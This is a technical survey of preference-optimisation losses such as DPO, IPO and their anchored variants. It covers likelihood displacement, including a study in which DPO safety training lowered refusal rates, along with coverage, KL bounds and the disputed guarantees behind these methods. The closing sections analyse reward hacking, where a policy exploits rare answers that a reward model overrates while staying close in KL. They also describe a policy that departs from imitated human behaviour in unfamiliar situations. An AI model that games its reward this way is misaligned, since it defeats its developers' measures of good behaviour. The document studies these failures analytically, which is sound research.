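For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. They sum the hidden states across all positions of each answer, which gives one vector per answer. The score is the dot product of the preferred and rejected answers' vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's vector. They ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from two public datasets, each from a different part of the score range. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer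 into the other did not predict the losses.

In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse harmful requests more often, and both refused less often. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

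For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the data taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", both answers became less probable, and here the probability shifted towards complying. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this shift and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The developer of a safety dataset would therefore have to discard most of it or collect pairs that differ more clearly. DPO caused no displacement on a separate dataset with more varied answers and human labels.

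### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland give a different account of where the probability goes. A language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax. When training pushes one token's probability down, the gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token gains most. If a token with a probability of 1% receives one large push, for example, the four probabilities in this table change as follows:

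| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 14% |
| Third | 9% | 6% |
| Pushed down | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token could lose only one percentage point of probability, but the most likely token gained ten, nearly all from tokens that training did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as answers written by people or other models often are.

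DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text and the model can adjust each token's score separately, this upward push cancels the side effects on other tokens, and the preferred token becomes more likely. The cancellation fails once the two answers diverge, because their later tokens follow different text. It also fails when tokens share features, as in the "No" and "Never" example. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Squeezing probably matters less in the refusal experiment, where the models had written the rejected answers themselves.

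To test their account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the preferred and rejected answers to 500 prompts, along with paraphrases of both, and none of these gained probability during DPO. They also recorded the most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the preferred answers had made during SFT (from −130 to −90). The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found the same pattern in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

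If unlikely rejected answers cause the squeezing, making them more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO. The resulting model was at first slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, and the most likely tokens gained less probability. These results support the explanation, although the extra SFT data may have helped in other ways.

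### When a fall in both answers is useful

If neither answer in a pair is very good, a policy that gives both less probability may be better. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers whose rewards depend on shared features. The rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the reference model gives each answer a third of the probability. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the first answer the best and contradict its conclusion.) The data compare only the first two answers, and people prefer the second, which has more of a certain feature. A model that has learned how this feature affects the reward can infer that the third answer, which has even more of it, is better still. At β = 5, the optimal policy gives the three answers 10%, 26% and 64%. The preferred answer therefore drops from a third to 26%, because the policy shifts probability to the better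 third answer, which was not in the data.

The same thing happened in a simulation with 100 answers and 16 features, where the best answer was missing from the data. Both DPO and online training raised that answer's probability and lowered the probability of the preferred answers. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that comparisons between some answers gave no information about the rest. DPO still moved probability to answers outside the data, but regardless of their quality.

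Whether displacement does harm therefore depends on how well the model generalises and how many good answers there are. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general chat, so displacement there may often be benign. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to weaken mathematics and reasoning, and notes that such questions have only a few correct answers. A larger margin is also not always better. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the loss to keep the preferred answer's probability up. This reduced the margin, but the models did better than those trained with ordinary DPO on a chat benchmark and in direct comparisons.

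### Coverage and unlimited KL divergence

Displacement can occur even among answers the reference model often gives. A separate problem, which Song and colleagues analyse through coverage, concerns answers it almost never gives. A reference model covers a policy if, for some constant C, no answer is more than C times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Global coverage requires this for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain reverse KL divergence of the reference model.

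They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Without it, DPO can end with an infinite reverse KL divergence even if it has learned almost the right rewards for the answers in the data. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50% each and never gives a third answer, D. People like A and B equally, so the right margin is 0. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and D 10% also has a margin of 0. No pair in the data contains D, so this policy has the same loss as the reference model, which is the lowest possible. But its reverse KL divergence includes the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite.

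A real language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference model gives D a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the same policy's divergence from it is 9.7 nats.

Online training with a KL penalty avoids this as long as the reward model's scores have a limit. Suppose that they all lie between −R and R. For the reference model, the penalised objective equals its average reward, because its KL divergence from itself is zero, so the objective is at least −R. The optimal policy must do at least as well, and its average reward is at most R. Therefore

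R − β KL ≥ −R, and so KL ≤ 2R/β.

With R = 2 and β = 0.1, the limit is 40 nats, which is loose but holds even for answers missing from the preference data. In online training, a policy that gave D 10% of the time would soon sample it, and the penalty would push D's probability back down. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, and its implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), has no limit. Online training would also lose its guarantee if a reward model could give D an unlimited score, but in practice developers clip or normalise rewards.

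This is consistent with the derivation of DPO, which shows that the two methods share an optimum if the policy's implicit rewards are right for every possible answer. Training on a dataset can at best make them right on average for answers like those in the data. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the answers in the preference pairs came from the reference model. For public datasets from other sources, they recommended first running SFT on the preferred answers, so that the reference model resembles the source more closely. This reduces the mismatch but does not correct the rewards for answers that neither the data nor the reference model covers.

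Song and colleagues found that DPO moved models far from their reference models. After one pass through pairs of Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was 45 nats away and a 2.8-billion-parameter one was 69 nats away. Adding a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers reduced these distances to 27 and 49 nats.

### IPO's bounded margin

DPO's constraint can also fail on answers that are in the data. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry formula matches their choices only when the difference in reward is infinite. The best policy under DPO then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer an answer, the correct difference in reward is ln 4,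 or about 1.39. But if a dataset contains only one comparison of the two answers, the observed preference is 100%, and no finite difference minimises the loss.

They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this, because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits the labels perfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this accidental protection, though stopping training early can replace part of it.

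Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a target. With h for the difference between the two log-ratios, which is the margin before multiplication by β, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. Training pushes the answers apart until they reach that distance and back together if they pass it, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling however far apart they get. The target comes from using the probability that people prefer an answer as its reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so a unanimous preference no longer implies an infinite reward.

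Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, and everyone prefers the first. DPO moves the first answer's probability towards 100% at every β. IPO gives it 62% at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference model. In a test with three answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO always converged on the winner, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. These tests used small tables of probabilities, not language models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that IPO can still overoptimise in language models.

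*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach a fixed target exactly and still rank the answers wrongly. If the reference model makes the rejected answer e⁸ times as likely as the preferred one, and the target is a gain of 5 nats in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, a policy that reaches the target still makes the rejected answer e³, or about 20, times as likely.

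IPO also limits only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the probabilities of both answers can still fall together. Razin and colleagues observed this displacement with IPO as well as DPO. IPO does not solve the coverage problem either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that if the data omit an answer, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, and Song and colleagues prove that some of these are infinitely far from the reference model.

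### Margins and other abilities

Developers sometimes compare DPO runs by their margins, which are easy to compute. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested whether models with larger margins reason better. He trained three 7-billion-parameter models at each of 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting each 200-step run from a fresh copy of the model. He scored them on short tests of logic, arithmetic, output format and other skills. The score was the log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

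For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score was −0.91 across the 13 runs, so choosing the run with the largest margin would have selected one of the weakest at logic. For Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27, so the relationship isn't general. Mistral did best on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, at β = 0.02, although its logic score had fallen from +0.15 at β = 0.012 to −0.02. Pollanen calls the logic scores there "strongly negative", but −0.02 is close to zero. The logic test has only three questions, and Mistral's scores on them at β = 0.01 were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the average is weak evidence about logic in general.

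In the derivation of DPO, a larger β weakens the pressure from the preferences, but Pollanen treats it as strengthening that pressure. His margins suggest otherwise if they include the factor β, as the standard definition does. Mistral's margin of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 would then correspond to a difference of 2,800 nats between the log-ratios, and its margin of 8.3 at β = 0.1 to only 83 nats, so the run with the larger margin would have separated the answers far less. Margins from runs with different values of β are therefore a poor measure of how far each model has moved from the reference model.

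He also reports that damage from a large β persists. Models trained at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 had an average logic score of −0.12, compared with +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01. But the first group trained for twice as many steps, and there was no run of that length at 0.01 throughout, so longer training alone might explain the difference.

Within a single run β is constant, so a growing margin does mean that the two answers are moving apart. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO on questions about financial filings, adding an SFT term that kept the probability of preferred answers roughly steady. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the probability of rejected answers. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from a filing, fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and fell by 30 points at choosing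 one of five labels for a question, a task absent from the preference data. Keeping the probability of preferred answers steady did not prevent this loss, but its cause is unclear because Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term.

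## Extra loss terms that protect preferred answers

Because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes much less likely. The simplest repair adds a second term for the preferred answer alone. With w for the preferred answer and m for the margin, the loss becomes

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)) − λ ln π(w).

The first term is the DPO loss. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, weighted by λ. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). Others call it DPO+SFT or DPO+NLL, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood, −ln π(w).

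### How the two terms move the answers

The SFT term adds λ to DPO's upward push on the preferred answer, which has weight β/(1 + exp(m)), and leaves the equal downward push on the rejected answer alone. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the weights are:

| Margin | Push up on preferred answer | Push down on rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0107 | 0.0007 |

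The DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, but the SFT weight stays the same. Once the margin reaches 5, training on this pair consists almost entirely of imitating the preferred answer.

The SFT term also separates changes that have the same DPO loss. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the DPO loss was 0.31 whether the preferred answer's log-probability rose by 5 nats, stayed the same or fell by 5. Adding the SFT term with λ = 0.01, measured relative to its value for the reference model, changes these losses to 0.26, 0.31 and 0.36, so the loss is now lowest when the log-probability rises.

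Liu and colleagues point out that, for any one pair, β only scales DPO's update, whereas the SFT term changes its direction. In the earlier example with made-up token vectors, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" from 15% to 79%. The SFT term's pull towards the preferred answer strengthens as that answer loses probability. At the start, each unit of movement along the SFT gradient raises the score of "No" by 0.33 and lowers that of "Yes" by 0.23. Once "Yes" has reached 79%, the gradient is larger, and the score of "No" rises by 1.58 while that of "Yes" falls by the same amount.

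With a small λ, the preferred answer may still lose some probability before the extra loss term reverses the decline. At β = 0.1, λ would have to be about 0.09 to stop "No" from losing probability to "Yes" at the first step, but 0.013 is enough to reverse the shift once "Yes" is at 79%.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the SFT term with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives the first two 45% each and the third 10%, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second answer has zero probability, regardless of how the policy divides the probability between the other two. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the best. With the SFT term added, the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the best answer. But this works because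 the answer missing from the data is a bad one. In Song and colleagues' example, the missing answer was the best of the three, and the same term would have made the policy less likely to give it.

### Other ways to hold answers in place

The SFT term keeps pushing up the preferred answer's likelihood, however high it already is. DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) adds a penalty only when the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model. Cal-DPO (Xiao et al.) pulls each answer's log-ratio towards its own target, which is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. IPO sets a target only for the difference between the two log-ratios.

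Song and colleagues' HyPO combines DPO with a reverse KL penalty on freshly sampled answers. The penalty needs extra computation but no new labels, and it can lower the probability of answers that don't appear in the preference data. Because it uses reverse KL, it gives little protection to preferred answers that were already uncommon.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* instead changes the penalty from which the preference loss is derived. Reverse KL is the average of t ln t over the reference model's answers, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y). An f-divergence replaces t ln t with another function, f(t), and the loss then uses the slope of f in the margin instead of ln t.

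The paper proves that this loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. For KL, t ln t is lowest at t = 1/e, so the penalty in the second problem is smallest when the policy cuts each answer in the data to about 37% of its reference probability. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the best policy cuts the answers in the data to 37% or less. To keep the penalty itself from lowering these probabilities, f must have its lowest point at t = 1 or above.

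The paper's own choice, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(ln t)², which is lowest at t = 1. The margin becomes

m = β × (ln t_w / t_w − ln t_l / t_l),

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer falls to a tenth of its reference probability, it lowers the margin by 23β, compared with 2.3β in DPO. The rejected answer doesn't have to move far either. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a difference of 200 nats for a margin of 2, while SquaredPO can reach it by cutting the rejected answer to about 2% of its reference probability, a change of 3.9 nats.

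The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model's summaries. These are the win rates:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were hardly better than those the model wrote before training. DPO's best result was hardly better either, so this experiment tests protection against damage more than learning. The researchers used settings that suit DPO, and tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results.

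Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The paper proves that its condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

| Method | What it holds in place | What it leaves free |
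|---|---|---|
| DPO+SFT | The preferred answer, pushed up without limit | The rejected answer |
| DPO-Positive | The preferred answer, at or above its reference probability | The rejected answer |
| Cal-DPO | Both answers, each near its own target | Answers outside the data |
| HyPO | Reverse KL on the policy's own answers | Preferred answers that the policy rarely gives |
| SquaredPO | Both answers, closer to their reference probabilities | Answers outside the data |

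### The disputed guarantee

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the SFT term guards against overoptimisation. They start from a cautious objective, which looks for the policy π that does best against the least favourable reward model r:

max over π, min over r of { L(r) + η × [r(π) − r(baseline) − β KL(π, π_ref)] }.

L(r) measures how badly the reward model fits the preference pairs. The terms r(π) and r(baseline) are the average rewards of the policy's answers and of a baseline set of answers, and η sets the degree of caution. If several reward models fit the data about equally well, the minimum is at the one that gives the policy the smallest advantage over the baseline. A policy therefore can't gain from a high score that the data don't support.

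Solving this directly would require searching for the worst reward model for every policy, which is impractical for language models. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the order, choosing the reward model first and then the best policy for it. That policy is the reward-tilted reference, so the KL-penalised part equals β ln Z, and the bracket becomes β ln Z − r(baseline). Writing the reward as β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z cancels Z and leaves −β ln π for the baseline answers, plus a constant. The same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss. If the baseline consists of the preferred answers, the remaining term is the SFT loss with λ = ηβ.

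They prove that with N preference pairs, the policy's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant divided by √N, so four times as many pairs halve the bound. The constant depends on how well the data cover that one comparison policy, whereas DPO alone needs coverage of every possible policy. The constant also includes the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the highest possible reward, and this factor exceeds 22,000 at R = 5. The theorem therefore shows how the bound shrinks with more data, but it doesn't give a useful figure for a particular dataset.

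The swap is the weak step. It is valid if the set of possible reward models is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members (Liu and colleagues' exact condition is slightly looser). Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, because a single network of that size usually can't compute the average of two networks' outputs.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows with a counterexample that the guarantee can fail without convexity. In the central part of the counterexample, a prompt has a safe answer S with a reward of 0.5, two rare answers X and Y, and a worthless answer F. One of the two possible reward models gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0, and the other reverses them. With 1,000 preference pairs, the reference model produces S 50% of the time, X and Y 0.05% each, and F the rest.

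About one dataset in seven then contains neither X nor Y. Both reward models fit such a dataset equally well. The SFT term can't separate them either, because the two resulting policies give S and F the same probabilities. (Huang and colleagues apply the SFT term to samples from the reference model. Applying it to the preferred answers would leave the tie in place, because those include neither X nor Y.) Suppose X is the good answer and training selects the wrong reward model. At β = 0.05, the policy answers Y 96% of the time and earns a true reward of about 0.02, although always answering S would earn 0.5.

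A larger β would keep the policy away from Y, but the full counterexample includes a second prompt where a large β keeps the policy too close to a mediocre reference model. On that prompt, the loss shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

The original cautious objective would favour S, which is worth 0.5 under both reward models. The swapped version would also favour S if the set contained the average of the two models, as a convex set would. Under that average, X and Y are worth no more than S, so the policy would gain nothing by choosing them over S.

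Huang and colleagues have the stronger theoretical argument, since language models don't meet the condition the proof requires. Their counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it relies on an exact tie between two reward models and doesn't show how often the SFT term fails in practice. Their method, χPO, changes the penalty so that it doesn't need convexity.

The experiments supporting RPO are encouraging but small. Liu and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters and confirmed that preferred answers stayed more likely than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. The margin of error is about 8 points, so neither result rules out a tie. On GSM8K, one of the models scored 49.9% after a variant of RPO and 45.3% after DPO. It had scored 45.4% before training, so DPO caused almost no loss in mathematics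 that the SFT term could have prevented.

### What happens to other tasks

Yuan's study of financial filings, in which a model lost 30 points at choosing labels, shows in more detail what the SFT term leaves unprotected. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with β and λ both at 0.5, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens. Training changed only adapters, totaling 0.034% of the model's parameters, in 8 of its 32 layers.

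The 647 preference pairs were synthetic, and the two answers in each pair were easy to tell apart. In 447 of them, the preferred answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. Yuan trained on 549 pairs, held back the rest, and repeated the run with eight random seeds.

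An ordinary significance test can't show that an ability has survived, because a small test may simply miss the loss. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which counts an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. Yuan fixed this plan before running six of the eight seeds, although no outside party recorded the date. Each task had 160 questions:

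| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three details from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Preserved |
| Writing a tool call in JSON, a data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown to be preserved |
| Routing a question to one of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not preserved |

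Whether a task was in the preference data did not predict how well the model retained it. Tool calls got slightly worse despite being in the data, while extraction, which was not in the data, stayed about the same. Extraction may have benefited from familiar material, since at least half of its questions concerned a company and section that were also used to create preference pairs. Routing requires only a label, whereas most of the preferred answers were long analyses.

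The SFT term seems to have protected the preferred answers during training. By the end, their log-probability was 0.05 nats per token above the reference, while that of the rejected answers was 14.2 nats per token below it. The correct answers to the test questions did not have this protection. Yuan measured them with the model's weights uncompressed and found that their log-probability had fallen by 0.15 nats per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on routing.

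These drops in log-probability don't translate directly into lost accuracy. Log-probability fell only 1.4 times as much for routing as for tool calls, but accuracy fell more than eight times as much. On extraction, incorrect answers lost more probability than correct ones, which helps explain why the model still chose correctly.

Most of the damage to routing came early. Accuracy had fallen by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 training steps and was down to 58.7% when the margin reached 3. It then recovered slightly, even as the margin more than doubled. Invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", peaked at 19.6% of answers around a margin of 3 and fell to 10.6% by the end, while wrong choices among the five valid labels rose throughout, from 14.8% at step 20 to 25.8%. Neither trend could be seen from the final margin alone. The final margin also depended on whether the weights were compressed.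 Yuan measured about 7 with the weights compressed to four bits, as in training, and about 3 with them uncompressed.

A strict scoring rule nearly led to a false conclusion about extraction. In a pilot run with a margin of 3, accuracy appeared to drop to 55.0% because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan's scorer accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.1%. Across all eight seeds at that margin, accuracy was 98.8% under the corrected rule and would have been 61.6% under the strict one. A similar problem had occurred in the code-trained models that Harmon and colleagues tested, where a change of format looked like forgetting.

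The study had no run without the SFT term, so the drop in routing performance could have come from suppressing rejected answers or from the SFT term itself, which trained the model to write long analyses. The study covers one small model, synthetic pairs and three tasks with strict formats, and the adapters reached only a few layers. It is still good evidence that keeping the probability of preferred answers high isn't enough to protect every other task.

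### Comparing the losses directly

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 variants under the same conditions. Each trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on preference pairs made from GSM8K, using five seeds, and Li scored them on the GSM8K test questions. Because 19 comparisons will produce some apparent winners by chance, Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO:

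| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value (threshold 0.0026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The top two losses both support the preferred answer directly, since ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT. This is at most a hint that such support helps. The results also don't show that the choice of loss makes no difference. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of one point, but a difference of 4.1 points did not pass the threshold, so the test must be much less sensitive than Li states. A software bug also made the final training loss identical across all five seeds for 12 of the 20 losses, which casts doubt on how independent those runs were.

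Li used each method's published settings without tuning, and Cal-DPO's training loss ended abnormally high. The ranking also may not hold for larger models, since SimPO was the worst offline method in the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. Li did not include RPO or SquaredPO among the variants.

The comparison also gives little evidence about forgetting. In a separate test of six training methods at 1.5 billion parameters, including plain DPO, average scores on three general benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's 59.3%. Scores changed so little that the test could not show whether an anchoring term helps prevent forgetting.

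None of these losses corrects a bad label. If raters preferred a flattering answer to an accurate one, the SFT term would make the flattering answer more likely, and would continue to do so after the DPO gradient had become small. Developers can therefore use an anchoring term to keep DPO from making the chosen answers less likely, as long as those answers are worth keeping. To protect an ability such as routing, they would need a loss term or training examples that cover routing.

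## When a small KL distance does not prevent reward hacking

A policy can stay within a fraction of a nat of its reference model and still exploit the reward model. KL divergence is an average over answers, so a change confined to a few rare answers adds little to it, even if the reward model scores them far too high.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't limit how high the proxy reward goes if that reward has a heavy-tailed distribution under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If we treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, heavy-tailed errors can make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too.

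Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The reference model then produces an error above one million once in a trillion answers. Now take a policy that gives such answers a total probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Errors above one million average two million under this formula, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by about 2,000. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

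0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999), or about 0.020 nats.

At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.002 units of reward. The true reward hardly changes, because 99.9% of the answers come from the same distribution as before. A higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper still:

| Errors above | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
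| 10 thousand | 10⁻⁸ | 10% | about 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | about 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001% | about 2,000 | 0.00003 |

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same trick fails. Giving errors above one million a probability of 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the proxy reward, but it also raises the KL distance to about 1,000 nats. At a KL distance of 0.020 nats, no policy can gain more than about 0.21 in proxy reward.

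The same difference appears in Z, the sum that the formula for the optimal policy divides by. With a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. With this exponential tail, Z is finite only if β is above 1. With a normal distribution, it is finite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues show that the true reward rises if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Light tails alone aren't enough. Independence helps because exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β), and the error factor then doesn't affect how the policy reweights outputs by true reward. The true reward therefore improves as it would under a perfect reward model. Favoring outputs with high errors adds to the KL distance, but a smaller β never lowers the true reward.

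Real reward models don't behave like this, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are dependent. They give an example in which true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. Almost all the answers with very high proxy rewards then come from the middling group, so selecting harder never brings the average true reward above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling answers.)

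To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, they examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL distance of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 units of reward.

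This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but samples of this size can't show what happens once in a trillion answers, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist near the reference model, not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, and the policy would practically never sample a one-in-a-trillion answer unless earlier updates had made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary training, proxy reward and KL would more often grow together. They consider a fixed KL target, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used, riskier, because a policy that has reached that target can still raise the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, to the detriment of its other answers.

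Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules out the extreme case. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, changing 0.1% of the answers can't move the average reward by more than 0.01. Clipping has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading, because a large loss and a ruinous one can get the same reward. It also doesn't stop ordinary reward hacking. In the earlier three-answer example, no reward was above 4, but the policy at β = 0.5 still gave the bad answer 91% of the time.

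### Closeness to an imitation

Developers train a reference model to imitate text by people whose behaviour they more or less trust, then use its probabilities to approximate what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy with a small KL distance from the reference model may still behave very differently from those people.

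Imitation learning keeps KL(people, imitation) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(policy, imitation) small, but neither limits KL(policy, people). Suppose people never take some harmful action, and the imitation takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(people, imitation) is then only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitation incurs no penalty, but KL(policy, people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

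The gap is largest in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start and then adjusts the weights according to how well each one predicts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For any hypothesis H, there is another, H′, which agrees with H until some event that has never happened before and then predicts whatever maximises the reward.
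2. If it takes k extra bits to describe the event and the switch, H′ starts with about 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of H.
3. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore still gives reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least about 2⁻ᵏ. A policy that switches to this behaviour pays at most k × ln 2 nats, once, however long it goes on.

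If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the policy's total KL distance is at most about 14 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, Mistral's open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral's base version was both the student and the reference model. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

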